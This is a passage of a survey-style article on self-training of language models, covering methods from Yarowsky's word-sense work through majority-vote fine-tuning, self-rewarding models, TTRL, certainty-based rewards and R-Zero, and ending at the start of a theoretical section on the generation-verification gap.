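# Self-training of language models on their own filtered predictions, and the assumptions it relies on

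## Origins and basic terms of self-training

In self-training, a machine learning model labels unlabelled data and then learns from those labels as though they were correct. In the version used with language models, the model answers questions that have no answer key, a rule selects the answers with the highest confidence, and further training makes the model more likely to give those answers. Developers often repeat the cycle several times. The appeal is mostly lower cost, since questions and raw text are plentiful, while a person, sometimes an expert, usually has to write the correct answers. The difficulty is that nobody ever checks whether the selected answers are right.

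### Language models and fine-tuning

Given a prompt $x$, such as an arithmetic problem, a language model assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$. A response is a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). The model computes a probability for each token given the prompt and the preceding tokens, and the product of these is the probability of the whole response. To get an answer, a program samples from this distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different tries. Alternatively, the program can choose the most probable token at every step, which is called greedy decoding.

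When a question takes several steps, the response contains a chain of reasoning $r$ and then a final answer $a$. Many chains can end in the same answer, so the probability of the answer is a sum over all of them:

$$\pi(a \mid x) = \sum_r \pi(r \mid x)\,\pi(a \mid x, r).$$

A single response shows one chain. Estimating the sum takes many samples and a count of where they end up.

Fine-tuning changes the distribution by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine all its probabilities. Given pairs of prompts and chosen responses $(x_i, y_i)$, the training procedure changes the weights to increase $\sum_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x_i)$. The chosen responses become more probable and, since the probabilities for each prompt add up to one, the alternatives become less probable. Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, its behaviour also changes on questions outside the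 training set, which is usually the purpose of fine-tuning. The formula does not depend on whether the responses are correct, so fine-tuning on wrong answers raises their probability just as readily.

### A worked example: two senses of "plant"

A small example illustrates the basic terms of self-training. In *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, Yarowsky (1995) set out to sort 7,538 occurrences of "plant" from a large body of English text into two senses, living thing and factory. The correct sense of an occurrence is its label. Labelling every occurrence by hand is slow, so Yarowsky chose one word to indicate each sense. The 82 occurrences near "life" were labelled as living things, and the 106 near "manufacturing" as factories. The remaining 7,350 were unlabelled.

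A simple classifier trained on the 188 labelled cases learned further clues: "animal" nearby suggests the living sense, "equipment" or "employee" the factory. Yarowsky applied this classifier to the unlabelled sentences. Wherever it gave one sense a probability above a set threshold, that sense became the sentence's pseudo-label, meaning a model's own answer treated as correct. The threshold is the filter, the rule for which pseudo-labels to keep. The classifier that produces the pseudo-labels is the teacher, and the classifier trained on the enlarged set is the student, which becomes the teacher in the next round. *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, describes the same loop in general form, ending when no unlabelled examples remain or none passes the filter.

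The loop learned many clues beyond the seed words. In the final classifier, "car" and "union" for factories and "flower" for living plants were among the words that ranked above the seeds "life" and "manufacturing". The loop had picked up these words from sentences that earlier rounds could already classify. With one seed word per sense, accuracy on "plant" reached 97.1%, against 97.7% for the same kind of classifier trained on hand-labelled examples. The average over twelve ambiguous words was 90.6%. Richer seeds and a further constraint raised it to 96.5%, slightly above the 96.1% of the hand-labelled version.

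The method did badly on one of the twelve words, "sake" (benefit or Japanese drink). Starting from two seed words gave 59.6% accuracy, whereas always guessing the more common sense would have given 82.8%. Seeds drawn from dictionary definitions raised accuracy to 95.8%, but nothing in the loop itself could show which seeds were better.

Yarowsky's algorithm kept a pseudo-label only while its probability stayed above the threshold. A sentence that fell below went back to the unlabelled pool, so early mistakes typically got corrected. But a strong clue could also become entrenched as evidence for the wrong sense. To counter this, Yarowsky widened the context window and randomly shifted the threshold. The method's success has been attributed more to properties of English than to the algorithm. Nearby words are strong clues to sense, there are usually several of them, and a word rarely changes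 sense within one document. In a hand-checked sample, repeated occurrences of a word had the document's main sense 99.8% of the time.

### From pattern recognisers to language models

*Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines* (Scudder, 1965) gave the first theoretical result on self-training. It analysed a machine that has to detect a fixed but unknown pattern occurring at random times. If a teacher tells the machine when the pattern has occurred, the machine converges with probability one on the best possible detector. Scudder proved that the machine does not converge on that detector when its own output replaces the teacher, but concluded that in any practical case it performs almost as well.

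Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien (2006), in *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning*, call self-training probably the earliest idea for using unlabelled data in classification, but they also see a weakness in it. Suppose the learning method picks, from a set of candidates, the classifier that makes the fewest errors on its training data. If that classifier's own predictions are added as labels and the method is run again, the classifier agrees with every new label, so its error count stays the same and no other candidate can have fewer errors. Retraining therefore returns the same classifier, and the unlabelled data have no effect. Self-training can change the result only if the learning method has some further preference, such as one for boundaries far from the data points. They add that any use of unlabelled data requires the distribution of the inputs to carry information about the labels.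 Otherwise, unlabelled data cannot help and may mislead.

Lee (2013) applied self-training to neural networks in *Pseudo-Label*, which *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) credits as the first use of the technique in deep learning for images. Lee's network assigned each unlabelled image the class it considered most probable and recomputed that choice at every update of its parameters, so the same network served as both teacher and student. Lee did not filter the pseudo-labels by confidence, but gave them no weight early in training and increased their weight gradually, so that the network first learned something from the real labels. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the error rate with 100 labelled images fell from 21.89% to 16.15%. The absolute gain was smaller with 3,000 labelled images, where the error rate fell from 3.72% to 2.80%.

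Lee's explanation for why this worked was that training on a model's own top choice pushes every prediction toward certainty. This lowers the entropy of the predictions and favours boundaries between classes that run through sparsely populated regions. The measured entropy on the unlabelled digits dropped from 0.0349 to 0.0067, but it would also drop if the pseudo-labels were wrong. Greater certainty leads to greater accuracy only under the additional assumption that images of the same digit cluster together, which is reasonable for handwritten digits.

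Language models that learn from their own reasoning date from 2022. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) prompted a model with a few worked examples to write out reasoning and an answer for thousands of questions. They kept the reasoning that led to the correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the process with the improved model. For questions the model got wrong, they supplied the correct answer as a hint, collected the reasoning that followed, and trained on it with the hint removed. On a test of commonsense questions, their model of six billion parameters scored 72.5%, close to the 73.0% scored by a fine-tuned model thirty times its size. Although the model generates its own reasoning, filtering that reasoning requires a gold label for every question, which is a trusted correct answer from outside the model.

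A few months later Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, dropped the gold labels. For each training question they sampled 32 responses from PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, took the most frequent final answer as the pseudo-label, and fine-tuned the model on every response that gave that answer. In one of their examples, the question asks for the total of a restaurant bill with a $10 appetiser, four $20 main courses and a 20% tip. Two of the three responses shown give the correct total of $108, while the third leaves out the appetiser and gives $96. The two correct responses go into the training set because they are the majority, but wrong responses would go in if the majority were wrong. Huang, Gu and colleagues accepted this risk because, on the training questions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, answers with a larger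 share of the votes were more often correct.

Gold labels can still be used in such experiments to audit the pseudo-labels afterwards. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports such an audit for every round of training. On one task, finding the longest run in a sequence, the accuracy of the model's direct labels fell from 87.1% to 54.9%, while filtered labels composed from smaller pieces of the problem stayed above 96% throughout. Both procedures count as self-training, so the term alone indicates little about label quality.

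### Neighbouring methods

Three other techniques also do without fresh human labels, and people easily confuse them with self-training.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of existing text. No one labels the text, but the targets are words that people wrote, so every passage can contain facts the model lacked. A developer with unlabelled text for a task can either continue pretraining on it or generate pseudo-labels for it. In *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, Shi (2025) developed forms of continued pretraining that outperformed leading methods for learning from a mixture of labelled and unlabelled data. A gain from unlabelled text therefore need not have come from pseudo-labels.

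Distillation trains a student on the outputs of a different and usually stronger teacher. The training procedure can be identical to that of self-training, down to the loss function, but the knowledge comes from another model. A recent example concerns Yarowsky's problem of telling word senses apart, on which standard systems had been stuck at 79–83% accuracy for a decade. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a frontier language model relabelled the corpus used to train such systems, and three of them improved by several points when retrained with nothing else changed. This is good evidence that the old labels had held the systems back, but it is no evidence that the systems could have corrected the labels themselves.

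The last related method improves answers at inference, when the model is used, without changing its weights. A model can draft an answer and revise it, or a program can sample many answers and take a vote. This extra computation has to be repeated for every question. Results from Huang, Gu and colleagues on GSM8K separate the gain from voting from the gain from training. The original model scored 56.5% with greedy decoding and 74.4% with voting over many samples. Fine-tuning on the majority answers and then voting again raised the score to 82.1%. Voting alone therefore accounted for 17.9 of the 25.6 points gained, and fine-tuning added the other 7.7. Fine-tuning also saved computation, because a single response from the trained model did about as well as a vote among responses from the original.

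### The information puzzle

All of this sits awkwardly with a basic theorem. Mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, measures how much knowing $B$ reduces uncertainty about $A$. Let $W$ stand for some facts about the world, $\theta_0$ for the model's weights before self-training, $X$ for the unlabelled questions and $\theta_1$ for the weights afterwards. The new weights result from the old weights, the questions and some random numbers that have nothing to do with $W$. The data-processing inequality then gives

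$$I(W;\theta_1) \le I(W;\theta_0, X).$$

Sampling, voting and retraining cannot give the model more information about the world than its old weights and the questions already contained. Yarowsky's 7,350 unlabelled sentences were real English, so they contained evidence that "car" tends to appear near mentions of factories. A list of maths problems presumably contains much less information about its own solutions. This leaves open where a gain of several points could come from.

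*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) describes the prevailing explanation of how self-training can improve a model. On this view, models contain "hidden knowledge", information that is present in the weights but hard to get out in a single response. Self-training would then make this knowledge available in ordinary use without adding any new knowledge. The majority answer may be an example, since it is a property of the model's distribution that one sample does not reveal. A later section covers the formal theory.

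The reply is consistent with the theorem, because the inequality ignores how much computation a task requires. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that computation alone can produce new usable structure for a learner with limited computing power. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games using only the rules and self-play. In the classical sense, the finished program contains hardly any more information than the short rules, yet it clearly learned something. The example gives only limited support for self-training, because the rules also determine who won each game. This gives AlphaZero a reliable check on its own play, which a model voting on its own answers lacks.

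*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), which is sceptical of self-improvement, also accepts that a change of representation or a deeper search can make more of a fixed stock of information accessible. It holds that new information comes only from observation, intervention and independent verification.

If that is right, self-training should fail when the model lacks the needed knowledge, and at least one experiment is consistent with this. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) describes an attempt to adapt Whisper, a speech recognition model, to Swiss German. Training on the model's own transcripts worked no better than training on the original broadcast subtitles. The transcripts followed the dialect more closely, but they had the same patterns of tense, vocabulary and phrasing that made the model's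 output differ from the reference transcripts, and training on them reinforced those patterns. The paper proposes two remedies from outside the model: training data written in the conventions of the target transcripts, or a correction signal from another system.

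## How a language model trains on its own answers

Almost every form of self-training for language models runs the same loop. The forms differ in where the score for an answer comes from and in how that score changes the model. For a model $\pi_t$ in round $t$, the steps are:

1. Draw a batch of questions $x_1, \dots, x_B$ that have no answer key.
2. Sample $n$ responses $y_{i1}, \dots, y_{in}$ from $\pi_t$ for each question $x_i$.
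3. Score each response with a number computed from the model alone, such as the share of the $n$ responses that reach the same final answer.
4. Filter the responses by turning the scores into coefficients $w_{ij}$: positive for responses to encourage, zero for responses to drop and, in some methods, negative for responses to discourage.
5. Train the model by adjusting its weights to increase $\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} \log \pi(y_{ij} \mid x_i)$. The result is $\pi_{t+1}$.
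6. Return to step 1 with $\pi_{t+1}$.

Ordinary fine-tuning uses a coefficient of one for every kept response and zero for the rest. Reinforcement learning, which gives each sampled output a numerical reward and makes the better-rewarded outputs more likely, also uses negative coefficients. Rounds also vary in length. In offline training, a developer labels a whole dataset once and fine-tunes for thousands of steps on those fixed labels. In online training, the developer labels a small batch, makes one update, and labels the next batch with the updated model.

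The score in step 3 is often a vote. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) proposed voting to improve answers at inference. On GSM8K, a vote over 40 samples raised PaLM's accuracy from 43.0% to 69.2% when the prompt contained no worked examples. The paper also suggested treating low agreement among samples as a sign of low confidence, and self-training uses agreement to filter answers.

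Surveys often treat self-training as a form of self-improvement. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) count a system as self-improving if it runs without continuous human supervision, even when a separate teacher model or verifier takes part. Self-training is the narrower case in which the model scores its own answers.

### One question and eight answers

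Suppose the model produces eight responses to the earlier restaurant bill problem. Five reach the correct total of $108, two leave out the appetiser and reach $96, and one adds a tip on the main courses only and reaches $106. The majority vote makes $108 the pseudo-label, with a vote share of 5/8.

In fine-tuning, the five responses that end in $108 go into the training set and the other three drop out. Reinforcement learning uses all eight. Most recent methods rely on an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each response with the others to the same question. If response $j$ has reward $r_j$, its coefficient is the advantage

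$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean reward in the group and $s$ its standard deviation. With a reward of 1 for agreeing with the majority and 0 for disagreeing, the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation 0.484. Each $108 response gets a coefficient of $+0.77$, and each of the other three gets $-1.29$. If all eight responses had agreed, every advantage would be zero and the question would have no effect on the update.

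GRPO is popular partly because it takes less compute than PPO, an older algorithm. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that PPO usually needs a second network, comparable in size to the model, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead. Both algorithms limit how far a single update can move the model, and GRPO commonly adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy.

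Now suppose the model tends to leave out the appetiser, so that five responses give $96, two give $108 and one gives $106. The arithmetic is the same, but the five wrong responses get $+0.77$ and the two correct ones get $-1.29$. With a gold label, the two correct responses would have received $+1.73$ and the other six $-0.58$. The loop runs the same way as it does when the majority answer is correct, and the vote share is 5/8 in both cases.

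### Fine-tuning on majority-vote reasoning

In 2022, Huang, Gu and colleagues trained PaLM on its own majority answers in a single offline round. The original model labelled everything, and the researchers then fine-tuned it for 10,000 steps on each dataset. They set no minimum vote share, so even a question whose top answer won only 9 of 32 votes went into the training set. The vote share did in effect weight the questions, because that question contributed nine responses while one with a near-unanimous vote contributed about thirty.

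They also rewrote each kept response in four formats, with or without worked examples in the prompt and with or without the reasoning, so a question could yield up to 128 training examples. Training on all four formats raised single-response accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 73.5%, but training on answers without reasoning raised it only to 61.6%.

The gains extended beyond arithmetic. With answers chosen by vote both before and after training, accuracy rose from 78.2% to 83.0% on DROP, a reading test that requires numerical reasoning, and from 90.0% to 94.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of commonsense questions. On ARC-Challenge, where the original model already scored 88.7%, the gain was only 1.1 points. Another model, trained on questions from all six datasets, also improved on six tasks outside its training data. On one of them, MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy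 rose from 72.0% to 81.8%.

In a variation, the researchers gave PaLM ten real GSM8K questions and had it write more in the same style. They kept only the questions on which its answers strongly agreed with each other. Training on these questions raised single-response accuracy to 66.2%, an increase more than half as large as that from training on real ones.

These results are dated. PaLM is several generations old, and since 2025 most work on self-training has used online reinforcement learning instead of a single round of fine-tuning.

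### Filtering by gold labels instead

STaR (Zelikman and colleagues, 2022) uses almost the same loop but filters answers by gold labels. ReST-EM (2023) applies the same filter to several sampled solutions per problem, fine-tunes on those that pass, and repeats. It grew out of an earlier method called ReST. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) note in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* that ReST selects examples with a fixed reward from outside the model.

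In the bad case of the restaurant bill, either method would keep the two responses that end in $108 and discard the five that end in $96. The model's confidence doesn't affect this choice, but it does affect the supply of examples, because if the model never samples $108, the filter has nothing to keep. STaR's hints are a way around this. The filter checks only the final answer, so reasoning with two errors that cancel out would pass.

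Both methods have also fallen out of use, but the gold-label filter is still used in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program compares each final answer with a reference answer, or runs generated code against tests, and the result is the reward. DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese reasoning model, is the best-known product of this approach. Papers on self-training now often use this approach as a baseline, comparing GRPO with gold labels to GRPO with a self-reward.

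### Models that grade their own answers

Voting works only if responses can match exactly. Two good cover letters rarely match word for word, so voting cannot choose between them. Yuan, Pang and colleagues instead had the model grade its own responses, and used the grades to form preference pairs.

"Self-Rewarding Language Models" fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading to produce a model called $M_1$. The grading examples were evaluations written by a model, kept only if their ranking agreed with human rankings. For each new prompt, $M_1$ wrote four responses and graded each one three times, awarding up to five points, one each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The response with the highest average became the winner $y^w$ and the one with the lowest became the loser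 $y^l$. If the two averages were equal, the pair was discarded.

The update was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs without a separate reward model. For each pair it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy of the model and $\beta$ was 0.1. The loss falls as the winner becomes more probable relative to the loser. Only the order of the grades counts, so a model that grades everything too generously can still produce useful pairs. The contrast with the loser seems to have been essential, since adding only the highly graded responses to the training set did not help.

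DPO on 3,964 pairs from $M_1$ produced $M_2$, and DPO on 6,942 pairs from $M_2$ produced $M_3$. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.94% for $M_1$ to 15.38% for $M_2$ and 20.44% for $M_3$. Grading also improved, although neither round of DPO included new grading examples: the model's ranking of two responses matched the human ranking 78.7% of the time for $M_1$ and 81.7% for $M_3$.

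The win rates may overstate the improvement. The average response more than doubled in length between $M_1$ and $M_3$, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length correlates with estimated quality. Human ratings in blind comparisons on 50 prompts moved in the same direction as GPT-4's, but the researchers did the rating themselves. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. The experiment also relied on other models more than its name suggests. A fixed chat model wrote the new prompts, and the researchers used Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, to decide when to stop training.

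The grades also depended heavily on the wording of the grading prompt. Before the model had seen any grading examples, it agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time using the five-point rubric, but 26.6% using a multiple-choice version.

Later work tried to improve how the model judges its answers. One variant had the model evaluate its own judgements as well. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) observes that existing methods did poorly in mathematics, and has the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole response.

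### Reinforcement learning on majority votes

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) moves the vote from the 2022 experiment into an online loop. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 responses per question, took the most frequent answer as the label, and used 32 of the responses for a GRPO update with a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The updated model generates the responses for the next vote, so the labels can improve during training. The method is called "test-time" because the researchers train the model on the benchmark's questions, without their answers, and then test it on the same questions.

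The main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model for mathematics from Alibaba's open Qwen family. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the average accuracy of a single response rose from 46.7% to 83.4%. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a much harder competition for American high-school students, it rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%.

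The majority vote also became more accurate. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that in TTRL's run on MATH-500, a vote over 64 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 66.4% of the problems before training and 85.2% afterwards. A single response from the trained model (83.4%) was far more accurate than the original model's vote, which had supplied the first labels.

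Zuo and colleagues found this surprising because they assumed that traditional self-training could not exceed the original model's majority-vote accuracy. In the 2022 results, PaLM had already passed that limit on OpenBookQA, scoring 93.0% with a single response after fine-tuning, compared with 90.0% for the original model's majority vote. Training on one question can evidently change the model's answers to others, so the accuracy of the first labels is not a strict limit.

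How much of the jump is better mathematics is harder to say. Zuo and colleagues also ran TTRL on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, separately for each of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500:

| Difficulty level | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens per response before | Tokens per response after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9% | 71.2% | 2,339 | 624 |
| 2 | 33.0% | 76.2% | 2,125 | 614 |
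| 3 | 36.3% | 76.3% | 2,121 | 672 |
| 4 | 32.5% | 58.7% | 1,775 | 784 |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3% | 39.2% | 1,751 | 985 |

The untrained model did worse on the easiest problems than on those of medium difficulty, and its responses, capped at 3,072 tokens, were longest on the easiest ones. Mathematical difficulty cannot explain that pattern. Probably the model often failed to stop, or to state its answer in the expected form, and training corrected this. Zuo and colleagues conclude from the same results that the gains shrink as problems get harder because the model has less prior knowledge to build on, which may also be right.

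Models already trained extensively in reasoning are a better test, since they can presumably finish an answer. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B gained only 1.3 points on MATH-500, where it started at 89.6%, but rose from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME 2024. By contrast, Mistral-Nemo-Instruct, which initially solved only 0.8% of AIME problems, fell to zero.

Zuo and colleagues also asked why TTRL works on AIME, where only 37% of the majority labels were right at the start. They found that 92% of the rewards still matched the rewards gold labels would have given, and call this a "Lucky Hit". A wrong answer correctly gets a reward of zero if it differs from the majority answer, even when the majority answer is also wrong. The model's mistakes were so scattered that the most common answer received only 16.6% of the votes.

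That 92% overstates the quality of the training signal. Suppose all eight responses to a question are wrong and only two of them agree. The vote gives those two a reward of 1 and the other six zero, so six of the eight rewards are correct. With a gold label, all eight rewards and advantages would be zero, and the question would not change the model. With the vote, the two matching answers get an advantage of $+1.73$ and the others $-0.58$, so everything this question adds to the update is error. TTRL's success on AIME therefore needs a further explanation, which involves how errors from different questions combine.

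Many variants have followed. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) lists several. RESTRAIN replaces the single majority label with soft weights over the answers and penalises low-confidence responses, Self-Harmony adds a self-play check on the label, and SPINE updates only the tokens where the model was most uncertain how to continue. The paper's own method accepts a majority label only under strict conditions and also uses negative labels to rule answers out. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the majority vote with an online form of DPO instead of GRPO, and argues that the field still lacks a formal account of when such labels are reliable.

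### Reinforcement learning on certainty

Two methods from May 2025 use no pseudo-label. They compute a reward from the probabilities the model assigns to tokens as it writes, so the program doesn't have to extract a final answer or compare responses. In principle, this also works for questions with free-form answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calls these rewards certainty-based and calls rewards such as votes ensemble-based. It reports that both kinds raise accuracy at first but lower it if training continues.

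Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor. Its reward is self-certainty, which is high when the model's distribution over the next token is far from uniform, averaged over the whole response. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset, with seven responses per problem, and compared GRPO with three different rewards:

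| Reward during training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Match with gold label | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Match with most frequent answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Unlike TTRL, this experiment used separate problems for training and testing. In mathematics, voting did almost as well as gold labels, and self-certainty scored a few points lower. Self-certainty did best on the two programming benchmarks, which had no counterpart in the training data. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its reward, which covers the whole response rather than only the final answer.

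The reported gain is even larger for the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, which went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K. But this model initially produced repetitive text, so its near-zero starting score is a poor measure of its arithmetic. Much of the improvement must have come from learning to write coherent responses.

The other method, RENT, rewards low entropy, meaning that the model spreads its probability over few possible next tokens. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, addressed the formatting problem directly. They trained control models with a reward for putting the answer in the required format, whatever the answer was, and others with a reward of 0 or 1 at random. They also ran TTRL and Intuitor themselves for comparison. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model that could already follow instructions:

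| Reward during training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 90.6% | 76.2% | 11.0% |
| Correct format only | 91.3% | 77.4% | 15.6% |
| Random | 91.0% | 77.4% | 15.6% |
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 93.3% | 82.2% | 17.2% |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 92.9% | 78.3% | 20.0% |
| Low entropy (RENT) | 91.1% | 82.3% | 27.0% |

With this stronger starting point, voting improves accuracy on MATH-500 by 6 points, compared with 36.7 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B in the TTRL experiments. A reward for format alone yields about one of those 6 points. AIME has only 30 problems, so RENT's lead over TTRL on that benchmark amounts to about three problems. Except on GSM8K, RENT was trained and tested on the same questions. On GSM8K, it improved this model slightly less than the format reward did, but it raised the accuracy of the weaker Mistral-7B-Instruct from 38.1% to 49.2%, while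 the format reward raised it only to 39.3%. Overall, there is good evidence that certainty is a usable reward, but only weak evidence that one measure of it beats another.

### Models that also write the questions

In the methods described so far, people wrote the questions used in step 1 of the loop. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has the model write the questions too. It trains two copies of one base model in alternation, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver learns from majority votes over its own answers, much as in TTRL. The Challenger earns the highest reward for questions on which the Solver's confidence, measured by its votes, is near 50%, and loses reward for repeating itself.

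The 50% target suits GRPO because rewards vary most when the Solver's responses are evenly split. If the responses all agree, their advantages are zero and the Solver learns nothing from them. But if vote share tracks accuracy as it did for PaLM, a majority answer with half the votes is more likely to be wrong than one with nearly all of them, so the target also steers the Solver toward questions with less reliable labels.

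Huang, Yu and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B-Base gained an average of 6.49 points over the untrained model on mathematics benchmarks and 7.54 points on general reasoning. They found that the larger Qwen3-8B-Base gained 3.81 points on general-domain tests after three rounds. Another team has since run the released code on Qwen3-4B-Base and also found an improvement, nearly all of it in the first round. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) reports that overall accuracy in mathematics rose from 56.8% to 65.6% in that round, then moved to 66.2% and 65.8% in the next two.

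The improvement also comes mostly from the easier problems. After three rounds in that replication, accuracy rose from 73.9% to 91.5% on GSM8K and from 66.9% to 72.9% on MATH, but fell from 34.9% to 34.1% on olympiad problems and from 8.1% to 4.2% on AIME 2025. A Challenger that keeps raising the difficulty should help most with hard problems, but there is no sign of that in these results.

Other designs change the Challenger's reward or add something to check the answers. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) rewards the Challenger for questions on which several solvers disagree, and beats R-Zero by an average of 1.34 points on three sets of competition problems. But one of its solvers is a Llama model, so the signal no longer comes from a single model. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model both proposes and solves programming tasks, and a computer can check the solutions by running the code. *Dr.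 Zero* (2026) trains a proposer and a solver to answer questions by searching in an external environment. *Absolute Zero* and *Dr. Zero* need no human-written questions or answers, but unlike R-Zero, they get information from a source other than the model's own answers.

The table sets the main methods side by side. Only STaR and ReST-EM use a gold label for each question.

| Method | Source of label or score | Filter | Update |
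|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-vote fine-tuning, Huang, Gu and colleagues | Most frequent of 32 sampled answers | Keep responses that reach it | One offline round of fine-tuning |
| STaR, Zelikman and colleagues | Gold label | Keep responses that match it | Repeated fine-tuning of the original model |
| ReST-EM | Gold label | Keep responses that match it | Repeated fine-tuning |
| Self-rewarding models, Yuan and colleagues | The model's own grade, up to five points | Pair the best response with the worst, drop ties | Two rounds of DPO |
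| TTRL, Zuo and colleagues | Most frequent of 64 sampled answers | Reward of 1 for a match, 0 otherwise | Online GRPO |
| Intuitor, Zhao and colleagues | Self-certainty, with no label | None, every response gets a graded reward | Online GRPO |
| RENT, Prabhudesai and colleagues | Low entropy, with no label | None, every response gets a graded reward | Online GRPO |
| R-Zero, Huang, Yu and colleagues | Most frequent answer to a question the Challenger wrote | Challenger's reward favours evenly split votes | GRPO for Challenger and Solver in turn |

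## Why filtering could make a model better, and what the argument assumes

Self-training without gold labels can still raise accuracy if a model judges answers better than it produces them. A filter based on the model's own judgement then keeps answers that are more accurate than the model's average output, and training on them raises that average. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a measurable quantity.

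### Reweighting a model's answers

Let $u(x,y)$ be the true quality of response $y$ to question $x$. In mathematics, $u$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so its average over questions and responses, written $J(\pi)$, is the model's accuracy. Self-training has no access to $u$. It uses the model's own assessment of each response, such as a grade or a vote share, and converts it into a weight $w(x,y) \ge 0$. Multiplying the model's probabilities by these weights gives a new distribution:

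$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\,w(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x)\,w(x,y')}.$$

A filter that either keeps or drops a response uses weights of 1 and 0. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the current model also fits this form, with weight $e^{s/\beta}$, where $s$ is the self-reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. A weaker penalty therefore favours high-scoring responses more strongly.

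The generation-verification gap is the gain in average quality from reweighting alone:

$$\text{gap}(\pi) = J(\pi_w) - J(\pi).$$

No training has happened yet. The next step is to fit a new model $\pi'$ to the reweighted distribution, and the fit is never perfect. If the quality of $\pi'$ differs from that of $\pi_w$ by at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \ge \text{gap}(\pi) - \varepsilon.$$

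The improvement, $J(\pi') - J(\pi)$, is the sum of $J(\pi') - J(\pi_w)$, which is at least $-\varepsilon$, and $J(\pi_w) - J(\pi)$, which is the gap. The improvement is therefore at least the gap minus $\varepsilon$. If the original model's accuracy is 60%, the gap is 20 points and the fitting error $\varepsilon$ is 3 points, the new model scores at least 77%.

The 2022 experiment with PaLM gives a rough idea of realistic sizes. With the vote as the filter, the gap on GSM8K was about 18 points, and the fine-tuned model's single responses fell only about 1 point short of the original model's vote. (The match is loose, because the original model's single-response score comes from greedy decoding and not from an average over samples.)

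A gap in percentage points is hard to compare across models. A model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point, and its few remaining errors are probably subtle. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the distance to the best possible quality and then averages over questions:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{rel}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_w}[u] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[u]}{u_{\max} - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[u]}\right].$$

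### The gap as a covariance

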